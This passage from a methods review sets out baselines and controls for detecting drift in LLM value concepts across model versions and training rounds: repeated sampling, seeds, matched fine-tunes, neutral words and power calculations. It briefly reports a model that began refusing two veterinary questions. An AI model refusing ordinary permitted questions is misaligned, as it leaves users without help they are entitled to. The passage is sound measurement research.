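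*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a model's bias changed between June and August, although the model name and prompt template stayed the same. One component of the bias halved while a related one did not change, so a single summary score could have missed the shift. The model also began to refuse two veterinary questions. In June it reasoned before answering on 59% of the repeats, but in the configuration the researchers later recovered, it reasoned every time.

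A large measured change may not come from the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes eight repeats of one experiment on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o in May and eight more in June. The average coupling score fell from 1.18 in May to exactly zero in every June run. The paper reports that the protocol and model name were the same, and calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in collecting or scoring the answers could also produce eight exact zeros, so an analyst should read the raw outputs before attributing the drop to the model.

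If the provider still offers the older version, the safest approach is to run it again alongside the newer one instead of relying on stored answers.

### Seeds and matched training

Error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts can be far too narrow. Kaplan found that two fine-tunes with different seeds differed on some internal traits by up to about 20% of the shift that fully harmful training caused. Choosing different test prompts changed the same readings by only 1% to 3%.

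*Assert, don't describe* (2026) shows why a claimed shift needs a matched fine-tune as a baseline. It trained models on sets of 100 passages and then measured how strongly they favoured animal welfare. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.774 before training, 0.663 after passages with hedged language and 0.805 after assertive ones. The hedged score is 0.11 below the original model's, but some of that drop probably comes from any fine-tuning on so little text, because most of the other sets also lowered this model's score.

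Scores for the hedged and assertive sets differ by 0.14, which this general effect can't explain. Most of the same sets left Mistral-7B's score at or slightly above its starting value of 0.594, so an analyst can't measure the general effect on one model and subtract it from the results of another.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) trained four models by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantially more drift from the starting models than reinforcement learning did. This comparison shows which training method changed the models more, but not which texts or rewards caused the changes.

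### What published studies have tested

There may be no study that follows a single value word through rounds of self-training. *SAHOO* (2026) comes close by tracking a model through cycles of self-improvement. Its measure of semantic drift is half the cosine distance between the embeddings of the current response and the original one. A cosine distance of 0.070 would be 0.035 on this scale, so thresholds from the two scales aren't interchangeable. The measure also covers the whole response, so it could rise because the model changed its layout or subject, and it can't show whether the meaning of "fairness" changed.

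*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) proposes a design better suited to value concepts. A model scores training documents against a constitution, a written set of principles. The developer removes documents that score badly and trains a new model, which rescores the rest. In the paper's example, a document's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the developer removes it in the second round.

The paper suggests that a document crossing the cut-off between the original model's score and its successor's could reveal drift in how models interpret the constitution. But a document near the cut-off can cross it by chance. To measure how often this happens, the original model would have to score every document twice. A second successor, trained with a different seed, would show how many crossings depend on the training run.

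In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 released models and placed the answers on ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. They treated each model's values as a distribution instead of a single point because answers vary between runs. In a separate emoji-prediction test, run five times at a temperature of 0.2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries.

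Zhang and colleagues found different value profiles in successive releases of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. They also found that written reasoning shifted the profiles, raising hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047 on average. Comparing releases that write different amounts of reasoning would mix this effect with any change in values.

A simulation can replace repeated sampling. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared the drift in trust-benchmark scores across releases of open chat models with the drift in 5,000 simulations where adjacent releases had the same underlying score. The observed drift was 3.6 times the simulated average. The paper reports this ratio as an effect size, not a p-value, because its simulation treats results as independent. But the releases answered the same questions, which lowers the noise, and results from different templates on the same checkpoint were correlated,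 which raises it.

The table lists the main baselines and controls in studies of value concepts and in related work on drift:

| Study | What it tracked | Baselines and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Dispositions after fine-tuning | Two samples per model, paraphrases, repeats on other servers, second seeds for three runs, matched fine-tunes, known doses |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances during post-training | Repeated answers, and runs that rewarded opposite stances in the same texts |
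| Zhang and colleagues | Ten values across model releases | Repeated queries, varied scenarios, reasoning on and off |
| *The Moving Target* | Trust-benchmark scores across releases | Simulated no-change baseline, three prompt templates |
| *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* | Paper reviews by model versions | Changed instructions and system prompts |
| *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* | Moral judgements under one model name | Same prompt template on different dates |
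| *Assert, don't describe* | Support for animal welfare after fine-tuning | Matched sets of passages with and without a feature |
| Yu and colleagues | Moral directions before and after post-training | The same layer in both versions |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxicity direction over rounds of conversation | Injected requests for toxic text |
| *SAHOO* | Whole responses over self-improvement cycles | Original response as the reference |
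| Lin and colleagues | Word drift in agent and human communities | Shuffled time periods, limited vocabulary, a second method |
| *Attraction, Not Adaptation* | Similarity of language in agent communities | Reordering in time, a group of long-term members |
| Kopteva | The combined posts of an agent population | Shuffled timestamps and post ages, a test in a later month |

The table includes no neutral-word baseline. There may be no published comparison of a value word with neutral words matched for frequency and number of senses, across training rounds or model versions. The closest equivalents are for internal activations. Nghiem and colleagues used neutral traits, and Tsatsos used neutral concept directions. The table has shuffled baselines only for populations of agents, whose posts can change without any change in a model's weights.

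Kaplan's study has the most complete set of baselines, but it measures dispositions rather than word meanings. Kaplan also reviews earlier studies of deployed models, including Naser's 2026 comparison of moral values across editions of 14 models, and notes that none of them reports how small a change it could detect. Among these, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes closest to a null test, finding that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

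Several apparent patterns in Kopteva's August 2026 study failed its controls. Kopteva divided posts into three age groups and ranked the distances between them. The order most common in April appeared in 24.0% of that month's samples but only 10.4% of May's, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. A permutation test on the three age labels was too weak to help, because three labels have only six arrangements and the p-value could never fall below 0.167.

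Another result passed its control less convincingly. The distance between the middle and oldest posts exceeded its shuffled value in 10 of 13 checks. A fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 13 tosses about 4.6% of the time. Kopteva examined three pairs of age groups, and if the pairs were independent, at least one would reach 10 of 13 by chance about 13% of the time. Kopteva proposes injecting a known change into an agent system in later work, so the study doesn't establish how large a shift its method would detect.

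### A minimum set and a fuller one

An analyst with access only to outputs can still run most of the baselines. A reasonable minimum would be:

1. Ask both versions the same questions in many equivalent wordings, including reversed ones such as "Is this unfair?"
2. Take two samples from each version, with the requests in random order over the same period.
3. Shuffle whole answers between versions, keeping the number of uses on each side the same.
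4. Measure at least 19 matched neutral words, chosen before seeing the results.
5. Repeat the comparison on another server, or on another day if the service hides its servers.

Two samples from each version, with 40 wordings and 25 answers per wording, come to 4,000 answers. A shift that beats the baselines supports the claim that the system now uses "fairness" differently. It can't show what caused the change or, for a commercial service, that the weights changed.

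The analyst can also inject a shift without retraining, for example by instructing the round 0 model to judge fairness by contribution and substituting these answers for 10%, 25% and 50% of its ordinary ones. The smallest share that the method reliably detects shows roughly how large a shift it could miss. This estimate may be too optimistic, because explicit instructions can change a model's style as well as its standard of fairness, which makes the shift easier to detect.

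A researcher who can retrain should add several runs of the real training with different seeds, the same number of matched runs, and a series of fine-tunes with known doses of the proportional standard. Kaplan also recommends using questions on which the starting model doesn't score near the top or bottom of the scale, and keeping every reply so that it can be rescored if a better method becomes available.

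### The cost of strict baselines

Each additional requirement makes a real change easier to miss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a real shift in "fairness" produces normally distributed distances with a mean of 0.080 and a standard deviation of 0.010. These distances would exceed the same-checkpoint threshold of 0.058 in about 99% of studies, the shuffled threshold of 0.060 in 98%, and the neutral-word threshold of 0.085 in only 31%.

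More text lowers the thresholds for chance, but it can't remove real movement in the neutral words. A more specific measurement may help more. For example, if the suspected change is from equal to proportional shares, the analyst can test for it directly with cases where the two standards give opposite answers.

An analyst who requires a significant result on every prompt can easily miss a real change. If each of ten prompts has an 80% chance of revealing the change and their errors are independent, all ten will reach significance only 11% of the time. Averaging the changes across prompts avoids this problem, and the analyst can still check that most of them point the same way.

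A matched fine-tune can also lead an analyst to dismiss a real change. Suppose five rounds of self-training move the model towards the proportional standard with or without the developer's filter. The difference between the runs would be near zero, so the filter isn't responsible, but the model's concept of fairness has still changed. Users would notice the change whatever its cause, so the analyst should report comparisons with both round 0 and the matched run.

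Rare judgements require especially large samples to test. Kaplan calculates that detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% with 80% probability takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Related paraphrases increased the variance up to threefold in Kaplan's data, which could raise the requirement to about 12,000.

The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how the result will be used. A developer deciding whether to inspect a new checkpoint may accept more false alarms, because a miss could put a changed model into use. Raising the chance of detecting a given change from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more questions. Or the developer can use a lenient threshold to choose which words to investigate, then generate new text and apply the stricter baselines before claiming that a value concept has changed.
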